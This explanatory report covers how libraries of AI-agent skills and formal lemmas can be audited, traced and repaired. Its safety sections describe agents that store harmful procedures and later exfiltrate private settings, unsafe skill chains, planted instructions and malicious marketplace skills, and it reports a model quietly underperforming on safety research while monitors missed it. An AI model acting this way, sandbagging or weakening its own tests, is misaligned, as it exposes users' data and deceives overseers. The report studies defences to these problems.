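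Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Beyond Compilation*, a later check with Lean showed that one of the statements people had approved assumed more than its source did.

### Prove2Me's audited core

Since judges are unreliable and expert time is scarce, another approach is to reduce the number of statements that need auditing. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* how this works on their platform, which the agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

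Each project, or mission, on the platform has a core that consists of the goal, the definitions it depends on, and "milestone" lemmas that mark the main stages of the intended proof. The person who proposes the mission must confirm each core statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it starts. The platform then locks the core statements, and agents can add any number of intermediate lemmas without an audit.

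The person confirming the core doesn't have to know Lean. An independent agent receives the Lean code and its definitions, but not the text they came from, and translates the code back into ordinary mathematics. The person then compares this translation with the original text. If the agent had seen that text, it might repeat what the code was supposed to mean instead of translating what was actually written.

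One example was a Lean statement that a certain set of whole numbers exists for a number n if and only if a second such set exists for n. According to the translation, the code did not require the two sets to be related, and the statement also covered n = 0. Neither point is necessarily an error, but a person reading only the Lean code could easily miss both.

The translation into formal statements can still be wrong. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing textbooks, warns that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the statements. Its developers therefore used AI reviewers only to help set priorities, and people audited every theorem the system was going to prove. On Prove2Me, a person also makes the final decision but may base it on a faulty translation.

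### Why unaudited lemmas are safe for one goal but not for the next

Suppose an agent writes the faulty `IsPrime` and the lemma `primes_end_in_7` while working on an audited goal about ordinary primes. To apply the lemma to 5, the agent would have to prove that 5 satisfies `IsPrime`, which is impossible. The bad lemma can waste the agent's time, but it cannot help prove anything false about ordinary primes.

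The same reasoning covers any intermediate lemma. The kernel checks that the lemma holds as formally stated and that the goal follows from it. It doesn't use the lemma's name or description, so a wrong description can't affect whether the goal is true. By this argument, people can trust the goal without auditing even the milestone lemmas. Auditing them is still useful because they keep the agents close to the intended proof.

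The lemmas stay on the platform after the mission ends, where other projects can search for them by description. Suppose a later project finds `IsPrime` and its lemma, described as "a fact about prime numbers". How much harm this does depends on what the project does with them:

- If it cites the lemma in the proof of its own audited goal, it is still safe, for the same reason as before.
- If it uses `IsPrime` to state its goal, the goal may be vacuous however carefully the agents prove it.
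- If it presents the lemma as a result in its own right, for example as evidence that a piece of software is secure, it is relying on a description that nobody has checked.

In the second and third cases, the project has made an unaudited item part of its core. Descriptions often overstate what was proved, even when the proofs are correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. The Fermat proof's restricted versions of famous theorems could mislead later projects in the same way.

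Such errors add up when a project relies on the descriptions of many items without checking them. If each of 20 descriptions independently had a 95% chance of being accurate, the chance that all 20 were accurate would be about 36%.

Auditing all 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof in advance would take about 4,900 hours at ten minutes per statement. Auditing each item only when a project first needs its description to be true would take far less time. Twenty items would take a little over three hours, if people had already reviewed the definitions behind them. If a statement depended on thousands of lines of unread definitions, as the classification of finite simple groups does, reviewing those definitions would be most of the work.

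## How can a skill be audited when no proof is possible?

Auditing a skill means combining several partial checks and repeating them whenever something the skill depends on changes. A lemma that Lean has accepted stays proved as long as its definitions and axioms stay the same, and if an update breaks the proof, Lean reports an error. A skill, however, depends on things outside the library. The web agent's function `open_marketing_reviews()` passed its test because the shop's menu had links named "Marketing" and "All Reviews". If the shop renames either link, the function fails, and the failure is easy to notice. But if the shop's search starts showing only the 50 newest reviews, `search_reviews()` still runs, and the agent reports a count that is too low.

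The base model, the tools and the safety rules can all change too. Li therefore argues that a library needs checks it can run again after a new skill first passes them.

### Six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Check | Applied to `search_reviews()` | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model judgement | A model reads the code and finds it sensible | Whether it works on the real site |
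| Unit tests | Searching for "satisfied" returns the two expected reviews | Every input nobody tried |
| Held-out tasks | The agent completes more tasks that played no part in writing the function | Which tasks it makes worse |
| Repairs and regressions | The agent tries the same tasks with and without the function, and a program counts those it fixes and those it breaks | Situations missing from the sample |
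| Contract | Before each use, a page of reviews must be open. Afterwards, every review shown must contain the search term | Anything the contract doesn't mention |
| Formal proof | The code meets a stated condition for every input | Anything outside the condition, including how the website behaves |

A skill that reads well can still be useless. Li cites a test of 49 public skills for software engineering in which 39 made no difference and three made results worse. In another study, an automated audit's ratings of 75 medical research skills had an agreement with experts of only 0.449, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

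Held-out tasks are more informative, but they become less reliable if a system keeps using the same ones to choose between candidates. Suppose it tests 20 skills that have no effect on 20 tasks that the agent normally completes half the time. There is about a 70% chance that at least one skill will appear to raise the score from 10 tasks to 14 or more. The final decision should therefore use new tasks.

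An average can also hide regressions. If a skill raises the number of completed tasks from 50 to 55 out of 100, it may have fixed five failing tasks and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 20. In the second case, it would be better to restrict the skill to the tasks it helps with. SkillGen, one of the systems in Li's survey, counts both fixed and broken tasks when it chooses between candidate skills. Ratchet's scoring rule did not compare the two.

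The comparison also needs enough tasks. PSN, a system that reorganizes its own skills, undoes a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If the agent had completed all three before the change, a single failure afterwards is enough to undo it. If the agent normally completes 80% of such tasks, PSN would then undo a harmless change almost half the time.

### How much does admission matter?

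*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a separate skill for each of 85 SkillsBench tasks. One session of the model wrote the skill and used it on the task. A second session wrote tests for the result and explained any failures, without seeing the skill or the first session's reasoning. Once a skill passed these tests, the system tried it on the benchmark's hidden tests, up to five times, and received only a pass or fail result each time.

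| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.1% |
| No verifier, so only the hidden tests' pass or fail | 41.1% |
| Background documents but no skills | 42.4% |
| Neither | 30.6% |

The 30-point drop is about 25 tasks, too many to put down to luck even though each version with parts removed ran only once. Skills written without the verifier helped the agent no more than the background documents did.

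This result is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the importance of admission, which Li takes it to support. Both versions kept the hidden tests, so the system without a verifier could still reject a bad skill, but it no longer learned what was wrong with the skill.

The 71.1% also overstates what an agent can do by itself. *Evolve Where It Matters* reports that the researchers wrote a background document for each task. They also scored the finished skills on the same tasks and hidden tests that had already rejected earlier versions. Even so, a skill that passed once did not always pass again. For 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), the system found a skill that passed the hidden tests, but fresh sessions using the skills averaged 71.1%.

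SkillWeaver, a web agent that practises and checks its skills before keeping them, provides a more direct test of whether this screening helps. Li reports that when its developers removed both steps, the agent did worse on the hardest web tasks than it did with no skill library. This fits the SkillsBench result that untested, self-written skills can do more harm than good, though the loss of practice may also have contributed to the drop.

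### SkillsVote: admitting only what the evidence supports

An agent can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the skill it used. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, describe a system that tries to work out the reason before it changes the library:

1. **Split.** It divides the record of a finished task into subtasks, each with one goal, one kind of evidence for success and at most one skill.
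2. **Attribute.** A model judges whether each result came from the skill, from the agent's own exploration or from something in the environment.
3. **Filter.** Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can change the library. The system keeps failures for diagnosis.
4. **Edit.** It combines discoveries that support the same change, then makes the smallest edit that covers them. If no existing skill fits, it writes a new one.

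The researchers compared this with skill-creator, which turns finished tasks into skills without the attribution step. The table shows average success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each system started with an empty library.

| Model | No skills | skill-creator | SkillsVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 80.7% |

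SkillsVote never scored lower than using no skills, while skill-creator scored lower than that with two of the three models. The gate therefore seems to prevent harm more than it adds capability. But SkillsVote also differs from skill-creator in how it chooses skills before each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate. The gains are also small. With five attempts per task, GPT-5.5's gain of 0.9 points is four more successes in 445 attempts.

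### Tests written by the agent that wrote the skill

An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding. If it wrongly assumes that a 3D scan is in millimetres, as one agent on SkillsBench did, it may write both a skill and a test based on that assumption, and the skill will pass.

CoEvoSkills reduces this risk by putting the verifier in a separate session, but both sessions use the same model and neither has access to the hidden requirements. In one task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period in days to five decimal places, which is a precision of about one second. A skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but only three of the four hidden ones. The verifier had accepted any answer within 1%, which for this planet is about 47 minutes.

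The verifier then made the opposite mistake. It rejected the agent's period of 3.24156 days because its own cruder method gave a less accurate 3.24158. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier can't replace the hidden tests, because it can't distinguish its own errors from the agent's.

Tests that an agent weakens on purpose would be harder to catch than honest mistakes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. At least some tests should therefore come from a person or a different model, and the agent that writes the skill shouldn't be able to see or edit them.

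### Contracts, and proofs of chosen properties

A contract states what must hold before a skill runs and what must hold afterwards. Unlike a test suite, it can apply every time the agent uses the skill, including on tasks nobody foresaw. The conditions checked beforehand matter most when an action is hard to undo. If the contract for a purchasing skill requires the total to be under $50, the agent can stop before it places the order, whereas a check made only afterwards would reveal the mistake too late.

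Contracts also help with repair, because the condition that failed shows where to look. Li reports that the ContractSkill system used failed conditions to fix self-written web skills one step at a time, and that the repaired skills did better than unrepaired ones on a benchmark of web tasks.

A contract, like a formal statement, can be too weak. If the contract for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The contract must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

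When a skill is ordinary code with an exact purpose, a program can sometimes prove that the code meets its contract on every input. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) did this in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* for 37 difficult algorithms, mostly for analysing networks. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Claude wrote a contract for each algorithm, and a person reviewed and locked it. Claude then tested the contract on random inputs and wrote the proof, often within hours or a few days.

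The lock also covered every definition the contract used, and other tools rejected proofs that relied on unproved assumptions. People therefore decided what to prove and occasionally advised on strategy, while the model did most of the proving.

The same approach can cover much more code if people prove only selected properties. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One of these proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the programs do what their users want.

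Proof could work well for the parts of a skill that calculate or convert data. It doesn't work for the website that a skill clicks on, because nobody has an exact description of the site and its owner can change it at any time. It doesn't work for written instructions either, because a model has to interpret them each time.

### A skill can work and still be unsafe

Most of these checks test whether a skill works, but a skill that works can still be unsafe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard setup. The agent succeeds, so its library stores the procedure. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends private settings out again. Without the stored skill, it would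 have handled the later request safely.

They call this skill misevolution. It follows earlier work, including the 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve*, on how agents can become less safe as they learn from experience.

To measure it, Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all using the base model MiniMax-M2.7. Each combination went through 25 series of tasks. Each series mixed nine harmful requests with nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the library carried over from one task to the next.

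All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from what the agents had learned.

Half of the learning tasks were harmful, far more than most agents would encounter. But in two combinations studied more closely, three harmful tasks were enough to raise the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%. After all nine, it rose to 41.3%.

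SkillsVote's gate did not reliably prevent this. With Claude Code, its library led to harm in 14 of the 75 new-session tasks, compared with none when the agent had no library. The gate checks whether the agent succeeded and learned something reusable, and a harmful task can meet both conditions.

Mao and colleagues then tested a defence called SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks the risky passages and another deletes or narrows them. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that keep turning up in harmful tasks. A second version accepts a repair only if the skill still works on some harmless tasks. The table gives results for the new session, averaged over two skill-writing methods.

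| Defence | Tasks with harm | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, which tightens the agent's setup using fixed rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, second version | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150 and completed far less of the harmless work. Choosing skills for usefulness alone also removed more than half of the harm. So it is unclear whether inspecting each skill for danger is worth the effort when fixed rules on the agent's setup prevent about as much harm.

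### Permission manifests

One kind of fixed rule is a permission manifest, a list of what a skill may do. `search_reviews()` needs to read and search one website. If its manifest allowed nothing else and the agent's software enforced it, even a badly wrong version of the function couldn't delete a file.

By contrast, the permission list in today's skill packages names tools the agent may use without asking the user first, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness*. In at least one major agent, every other tool remains available, so the list doesn't restrict what the agent can use.

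In one study of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, about half showed evidence that they could run system commands, and 13% that they could reach passwords or other credentials. Only 770 declared any permissions, and 59% of those declared less than they could do. A model inferred these abilities from the skills' files, so the figures are estimates of what the skills could do and don't show that they did it.

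Researchers found the opposite problem on phones, where apps asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, whereas a skill works just as well if its manifest leaves one out. In a self-built library, the agent would write the manifests as well as the skills, so the manifests would be of little use unless other software enforced them.

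Even an accurate manifest of a skill's permissions can be too broad. A skill with permission to run system commands can do almost anything the agent can, so a useful manifest would have to name particular files, programs and websites.

### Skills that are safe only apart

Suppose one skill exports customer records to a shared folder, and another publishes everything in that folder every night. Each may have passed a careful review, but together they publish the customers' details. Two skills can also be unsafe together when one brings in text from outside and the other can take serious actions, because the agent may treat the text as an instruction.

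Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, looked for unsafe combinations among 13,598 skills that had each passed a marketplace's security review. They recorded what kind of data each skill takes in, puts out and can affect, then searched for routes by which private or untrusted data could reach a dangerous action. They found 612 unsafe chains. In tests with three agents and three models, the harm occurred 79% of the time on average.

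Better reviews of individual skills might have prevented some of these chains. A second scanner labelled every skill in the chain safe in only 13.7% of cases. But a reviewer can't reject every skill that reads outside text or runs programs, because many useful skills do one or the other.

The number of combinations also grows faster than the library. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 200 has 19,900. A library of 13,598 skills has about 92 million, which would take nearly three years to check at one per second. If skills build on one another, as compounding requires, the library needs either a way to rule out most combinations automatically or limits on what data can pass between skills.

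### The audited skill graph

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a library that checks the links between skills as well as the skills themselves. Their design, ASG-SI, works as follows:

1. A program extracts a reusable procedure from a successful task and gives it a contract.
2. A separate verifier replays the procedure on held-out tasks and under slightly changed conditions. The agent can't alter the verifier or its records.
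3. The verifier saves an evidence bundle with the inputs, the results of each check and the version of the verifier, so that somebody else can repeat the decision.
4. If the procedure passes, it joins a graph in which each link states how one skill's output may feed into another.
5. The system repeats the tests from time to time, or when the base model changes.

This would catch many of the failures described above, including the renamed menu link if a repeat test came soon enough. It might not stop the customer records from being published. The exporting skill produces a file and the publishing skill accepts one, so connecting them is valid unless the contract also specifies which data is private. Huang and Huang acknowledge that a skill with a weak contract can pass its tests and still fail in unusual cases, while a strict contract could keep out useful skills.

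The design is largely untested, since Huang and Huang provide a small working prototype and an evaluation plan but no results. The prototype's tasks have exact answers and its tools always give the same output for the same input, which makes replay much easier than on a live website.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Li's survey lists eight measures that a safe deployment would need. Public registries are a large part of why these measures are needed. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into one major marketplace.

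| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Scan each skill before admission | Tested: one scanner found 82.5% of vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct |
| Watch for misleading descriptions in registries | Researchers have measured the problem but not a defence |
| Require a manifest of permissions and dependencies | Pandey and colleagues found that existing lists are rare and often incomplete, and nothing enforces them |
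| Check at each use whether the skill suits the request | Tested on a benchmark, where it beat looking at only the skill or only the request |
| Limit files, network access and output while a skill runs | Researchers have measured leaks of passwords and keys, but fixes are only partial |
| Log every addition, edit, merger and removal | Designs such as ASG-SI, with no large test |
| Review skills against the rules of a field before release | Tested on the 75 medical skills, with only moderate agreement with experts |
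| Set marketplace rules for ownership, removal and disclosure | Registries removed 93.6% of the skills that one study reported, but other rules are mostly untested |

Most of these tests covered one measure at a time. SafeEvolve, which came after Li's survey, combines several measures. It checks each skill when it is written and when it is used, and keeps a history of the skill, but it ran on only one base model.

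An agent that uses only its own skills has little need for marketplace rules or a registry monitor, but it needs the log more than a marketplace does, because it may rewrite the same skill dozens of times without anyone watching. Li estimates that such a log would have to handle 100 to 1,000 edits a day. Nobody has yet shown that ASG-SI's evidence bundles are practical at that rate.

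## How could a bad item be traced and removed?

To remove a bad item properly, people or programs have to find everything the system has built on it and decide which of it can stay. Tracing takes almost no time if the library has recorded every dependency. Lean records them all, but a skill can depend on another without any record of it. Even a perfect removal leaves some damage, because an agent may already have acted on the item, shared it or trained on it.

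### What the record has to contain

Provenance is the record of an item's origin, dependencies, checks and changes. Li notes that ordinary version control shows who edited a file and when, but not which task or test justified letting an item into the library. A fuller record for `search_reviews()`, the web agent's function, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for `search_reviews()` | What people could find out from it |
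|---|---|---|
| Content hash, a short code computed from the item's exact text | The hash of the function's code | Whether the function in use is the one that passed the test |
| Model and prompt | The model's version, and the instruction to turn a finished task into functions | What else the same model wrote, if it proves unreliable |
| Source task | Counting the reviews that mention "satisfied" | Whether something misleading on the page could have got into the function |
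| Verifier and result | A replay in the browser, then a pass from a model acting as judge | What else the same judge approved, if it proves too lenient |
| Dependencies | The shop's search box, and any skills the function calls | What to recheck when one of them changes |
| Later edits | Each change, the reason for it, and the hashes before and after | Which edit introduced a fault |

Some research systems already keep records like these. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent for ordinary desktop programs that freezes a copy of its library for each round of tasks, numbers the versions of its skills and keeps provenance records.

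An item's dependencies are the hardest part of its record to fill in. Lean can't check a proof without the definitions and theorems the proof uses, so a complete list is always available. For code, a program can look up which functions call which. But a model may have had twenty stored skills in its context when it wrote a new one, and the log won't record which of them it used. *MemShift* (2026), a study of the memories agents keep about people, found that a list of what a system read only approximates what a derived item depends on.

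### Why merging and splitting complicate the history

Li's record for a skill adds three fields to the four parts in Jiang and colleagues' definition. They cover how the system can edit the skill, how it can recheck the skill, and which version replaces which. The last field is complicated because several of the ten kinds of edit Li lists produce versions that don't have exactly one predecessor.

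| Edit | What it does | What the history has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Add, distill | Puts a new skill in the library; "distill" here means condensing records of finished tasks into a skill | The tasks it came from |
| Refine, rewrite | Changes a skill's contents; a rewrite may also change how other skills call it | The old version and, for a rewrite, every caller |
| Abstract | Turns a specific procedure into a general template | The original, which may be the only part anyone tested |
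| Compose | Chains several skills into one | Every component and its version |
| Merge | Combines several skills into one | Which passage came from which skill |
| Split | Divides one skill into several | Which passages each new skill received |
| Prune | Removes or quarantines a skill | The reason, and the contents in case the removal was a mistake |
| Rerank | Changes how readily the search returns a skill | The old ranking, since a bad skill does more damage if agents use it more |

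Suppose an agent merges a skill for reading ledgers with one for removing duplicate entries, and later splits the result into three new skills. An auditor discovers that the skill for removing duplicates came from a task in which somebody planted a false instruction. All three new skills may contain part of it. Unless the library's history shows where each passage came from, the only safe choice is to withdraw all three.

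Repeated merging makes this worse. After five rounds in which the agent merges skills in pairs, one skill can have 32 original sources, and a problem with any of them puts the whole skill in doubt. Splitting a merged skill also leaves its parts without test results of their own. If the merged skill worked in 180 of 200 uses, that record doesn't show how well each part will work after the split.

A log of every merge and split, detailed enough to reverse them one by one, would solve much of the problem of tracing and removing a bad item. Li treats how to keep such a log as an open question.

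### What a signature can establish

Software developers face a similar problem, because most programs include code from many other people. Three widely used sets of standards and tools help them check where a program came from:

- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance for how people produced a piece of software. Its provenance statement names the finished file by its hash, the service that built it and the inputs to the build. At higher levels, the statement is harder to forge.
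- **in-toto** provides a format for signed statements about each step of production. A project's owner can specify which steps must take place, such as a test, and who may carry them out.
- **Sigstore** provides tools for signing software. It ties a signature to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build job, and enters it in a public log.

In a skill library, these tools could show that someone changed a skill after its test, or that the skill was never tested. They can't show that the test was good. `IsPrime`, the faulty definition that no number satisfies, could still have a correct hash, a genuine signature and a valid record of Lean accepting it.

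Outsiders can sometimes confirm a program's record by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing the hashes. This works only when the process always gives the same result, and a language model may write a different skill each time from the same prompt. Li lists signatures that link each skill to the task and test behind it as one possible way to make edits traceable, but these are so far only a proposal.

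### From a failed task to the faulty skill

A failure may come from a skill several calls below the one the agent chose. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes PSN, an agent that plays Minecraft and similar games. When a task fails, PSN works down from the main skill through the skills it called, using a language model to judge what went wrong at each level. PSN then repairs only skills that ran during the task. Repairs involving more than one skill covered 2.7 skills on average with GPT-5 mini and 5.0 with a weaker model, so a weaker model seems to locate faults less precisely.

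*GraphSkillAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, 2026) compares each failed task with similar tasks that succeeded. It leaves the library unchanged if the skill was right but the agent didn't follow it, or if the evidence doesn't point to a particular rule. On three benchmarks, choosing what to edit this way gave scores 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than choosing at random among rules of a suitable type.

### Ten skills, one of them faulty

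In a made-up example, a shop's agent has ten skills. One of them, `read_price`, reads prices from product pages but ignores decimal commas, so it reads €12,50 as €1250. Another, `order_total`, has two versions that both passed their tests. One adds up prices from product pages, and the other adds up amounts from invoices.

| Skill | What it needs | Status once `read_price` is gone |
|---|---|---|
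| `read_price` | – | Out |
| `read_invoice` | – | In |
| `open_orders` | – | In |
| `count_orders` | `open_orders` | In |
| `order_total` | `read_price` or `read_invoice` | In |
| `add_tax` | `order_total` | In |
| `monthly_report` | `order_total` and `open_orders` | In |
| `price_table` | `read_price` | Out |
| `find_cheapest` | `price_table` | Out |
| `reorder` | `find_cheapest` and `open_orders` | Out |

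A program can work out the last column as follows:

1. **Withdraw.** Take out `read_price` and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This removes seven skills and leaves three.
2. **Restore.** Put back any skill that still has everything it needs in at least one version. `order_total` returns because `read_invoice` is still there.
3. **Repeat.** `add_tax` and `monthly_report` can now return too. The next pass restores nothing, so the program stops.

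Deleting everything downstream would have removed three good skills from the library. Withdrawing all seven before restoring any also prevents skills from being kept only because they appear to support each other. This could happen with `price_table` and `find_cheapest` if the agent sometimes refilled `price_table` with results from `find_cheapest`, even though both derive from `read_price`.

The surviving skills are only as reliable as the second justification. If the agent had tested `read_invoice` by comparing its amounts with those from `read_price`, that test would now be worthless, even though neither skill calls the other. So the record must also include what each test relied on.

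### Truth maintenance

This procedure comes from truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed to track the reasons for a program's beliefs. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to the memory of AI agents, summarizes the two classic designs. Jon Doyle's 1979 system records justifications for each belief and relabels beliefs that lose their support. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of basic assumptions that would be enough to support it.

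If the three skills without needs are the basic assumptions in the shop example, `monthly_report` has two sets:

{`read_price`, `open_orders`} and {`read_invoice`, `open_orders`}.

When `read_price` turns out to be faulty, the system crosses out every set that contains it and drops any skill with no sets left. It doesn't have to trace anything, and it can check just as quickly what would happen if `read_invoice` were faulty instead. But the number of sets can grow exponentially. A skill that needs ten others, each with two independent sources of support, can have 2^10 = 1,024 sets.

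Withdrawing a belief is also different from asserting its opposite, a distinction that *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces to the formal theory of belief revision. A supplier that `find_cheapest` picked may still be the cheapest, but the agent no longer has a reason to think so. *PACMI* adds that a system should keep a replaced record, because it still correctly answers questions about the past. An auditor would need that record to find out why the agent placed an order last month.

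### What happens when some links are missing

In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that applies the same idea to conversations took less than a microsecond to find everything a withdrawn statement affected, even after 2,000 turns. This figure is for a program that already has the correct dependencies.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MemoRepair, that withdraws and repairs items in an agent's memory, including its skills. To measure the effect of missing links, the researchers deleted some of the recorded links and counted how many affected items stayed in service.

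| Links missing | Affected items still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The effect is so large because one missing link can hide everything after it. If each affected item were connected to the bad one by a single chain of 19 links, the chance of at least one break with 1% of links missing would be

1 − 0.99^19 ≈ 17%.

The same formula comes within about two and a half points of the other three figures. Mathlib's dependency graph has 84 layers, and a chain that long would break 57% of the time. Mathlib avoids this problem because Lean's list is complete, but a skill library of similar depth would not. Compounding requires skills to build on one another, and the more they do, the more complete the library's records have to be.

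Researchers have only started to fill in missing links automatically. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts the reasons for each memory from a conversation while seeing only part of the memory store. *PACMI* used annotated dependencies in its tests and left inferring them from text for future work.

### Lemmas and skills go wrong in different ways

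A lemma that rests on a wrong definition still has a valid proof, but it is about the wrong thing. Suppose somebody corrects `IsPrime` so that a prime may have 1 as a divisor. Lean then rechecks every lemma that uses the definition:

- "Every prime is greater than 1" keeps its proof, and is now about real primes.
- "No prime greater than 2 is even" is true of real primes, but its old proof may have relied on there being no primes at all. It then needs a new one.
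- "Every prime ends in 7" is false of real primes, so no proof will ever work.

Lean reports which proofs fail, but people or agents still have to find out whether the lemma behind each failed proof is false or just needs a new proof.

A second proof wouldn't have protected any of these lemmas, because the wrong definition is part of what they state. It helps when the first proof is at fault, for example because it used an extra axiom or exploited a kernel bug. Prove2Me, the platform the Fermat agents used, lets a theorem have several independent proofs. ProofEvolve similarly allows alternative arguments for a statement while it searches. Its proof graph counts the statement as proved if every part of at least one of those arguments is proved. This rule kept `order_total` in the library.

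A skill built on a faulty skill may fail, which makes the fault easy to notice. If `read_price` had returned an error, `price_table` would have stopped working the same day. A wrong but plausible number can go unnoticed for months, and the agent may adjust other skills to fit it. Suppose the agent noticed that the prices in its table were 100 times too high and made `price_table` divide by 100. Once somebody repairs `read_price`, the prices will be 100 times too low. Dependent skills therefore need to be tested again after a repair as well as after a removal.

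### Putting items back into service

MemoRepair takes every affected item out of service before it repairs any of them. It then decides whether to drop, recompute, rewrite or retrain each item, and it puts an item back only after the item passes its checks and everything it depends on is back in service. In the researchers' tests, skipping the initial removal roughly halved the repair time, but the agent could keep using every affected item during the repair.

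MemoRepair also decides which repairs are worth doing. Suppose that, on a common scale, rebuilding `price_table` takes 3 units of work and is worth only 1 by itself, while repairing `find_cheapest`, which depends on the table, takes 1 and is worth 6. A rule that judged each repair separately would skip the table, and then `find_cheapest` couldn't return either. Repairing both takes 4 units of work and is worth 7. MemoRepair finds the best combination exactly, using a standard method for problems of this form.

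The MemoRepair paper compares its system with six existing memory systems that update their records without tracing what depends on them. After a deletion, correction or change of tools, more than 92% of the actions these six systems produced still relied on outdated information. The figure for MemoRepair was zero, but its design guarantees this if the dependency records are complete, so the result isn't evidence of how well it would work with ordinary records.

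On a benchmark of tool use, 45% of the items that looked repairable returned to service after a correction, compared with 49% when the system attempted every possible repair, using almost twice the resources. After a deletion, only 22% returned. A library can therefore lose much of what it has built on a source when that source is removed, even with a good repair system.

A new problem may also arise before earlier repairs are finished. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes that each round of checking cover everything downstream of a new change or an earlier failed check.

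### Keep, replace or revert

Existing systems handle bad items very differently. Ye and colleagues prove that ProofEvolve never removes a lemma from its library. This is reasonable if all the lemmas are proved in one fixed version of Lean and Mathlib, since none of them can become false. But useless lemmas also stay forever, and the guarantee doesn't cover an update in which Mathlib retires a name that some lemmas use.

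On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a statement after publication. Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that agents can cite a theorem without worrying that it will change. To correct a mistake, an agent publishes a new statement. In one project, an agent based part of a proof on the lemma `gotsman_linial`, which another agent proved false. The first agent then published `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added the missing boundary condition and completed that part of the proof. This method works less well for a statement that is true but unfaithful to the intended claim, because no agent can disprove it.

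Skill systems are more willing to change what they have stored. *Selm* can delete a skill from its active library, and several others test an edit and undo it if the results are bad:

- **PSN** logs the reverse of each reorganization, so that it can undo one that makes the agent worse.
- **GraphSkillAA** treats linked edits as one unit. If it adds a rule together with a link to an existing rule, it keeps or removes both. It retests the tasks the edit could affect and keeps the edit only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and leaves unsolved combined. It then tests all the surviving edits together.
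- **Skill-V**, which Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, introduced, gives each skill a checklist of expected behaviour. A revised checklist replaces the old one only if it predicts success and failure on stored past attempts at least as well. This doesn't test directly whether the agent completes more tasks, and the system stores only a limited number of attempts.

An edit can pass such a test without solving the original problem. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, the agent for desktop programs sometimes revised a skill repeatedly, with each edit accepted, and still failed the task that had prompted the changes.

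When these systems undo an edit, they mostly do so soon after making it. Undoing an old edit is harder because other items may now depend on it. A system could restore a copy of the library from before the mistake, but it would lose the good items added since. If it adds 100 items a day and discovers the fault after 30 days, it would lose 3,000 items, even if only 40 of them depended on the bad one.

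| Mechanism | How far it has come |
|---|---|
| A complete list of which theorems and definitions a proof uses | In everyday use in Lean |
| Numbered skill versions with provenance records | Working research systems |
| Testing a recent edit and reverting it | Working research systems |
| Withdrawing everything downstream of a bad item | Tested on agent memory, with the dependencies already known |
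| Inferring missing dependencies from text | Early experiments |
| Undoing one old edit from a log of merges, splits and rewrites | Proposed |
| Signatures linking each skill to the task and test behind it | Proposed |

### Actions and copies outside the library

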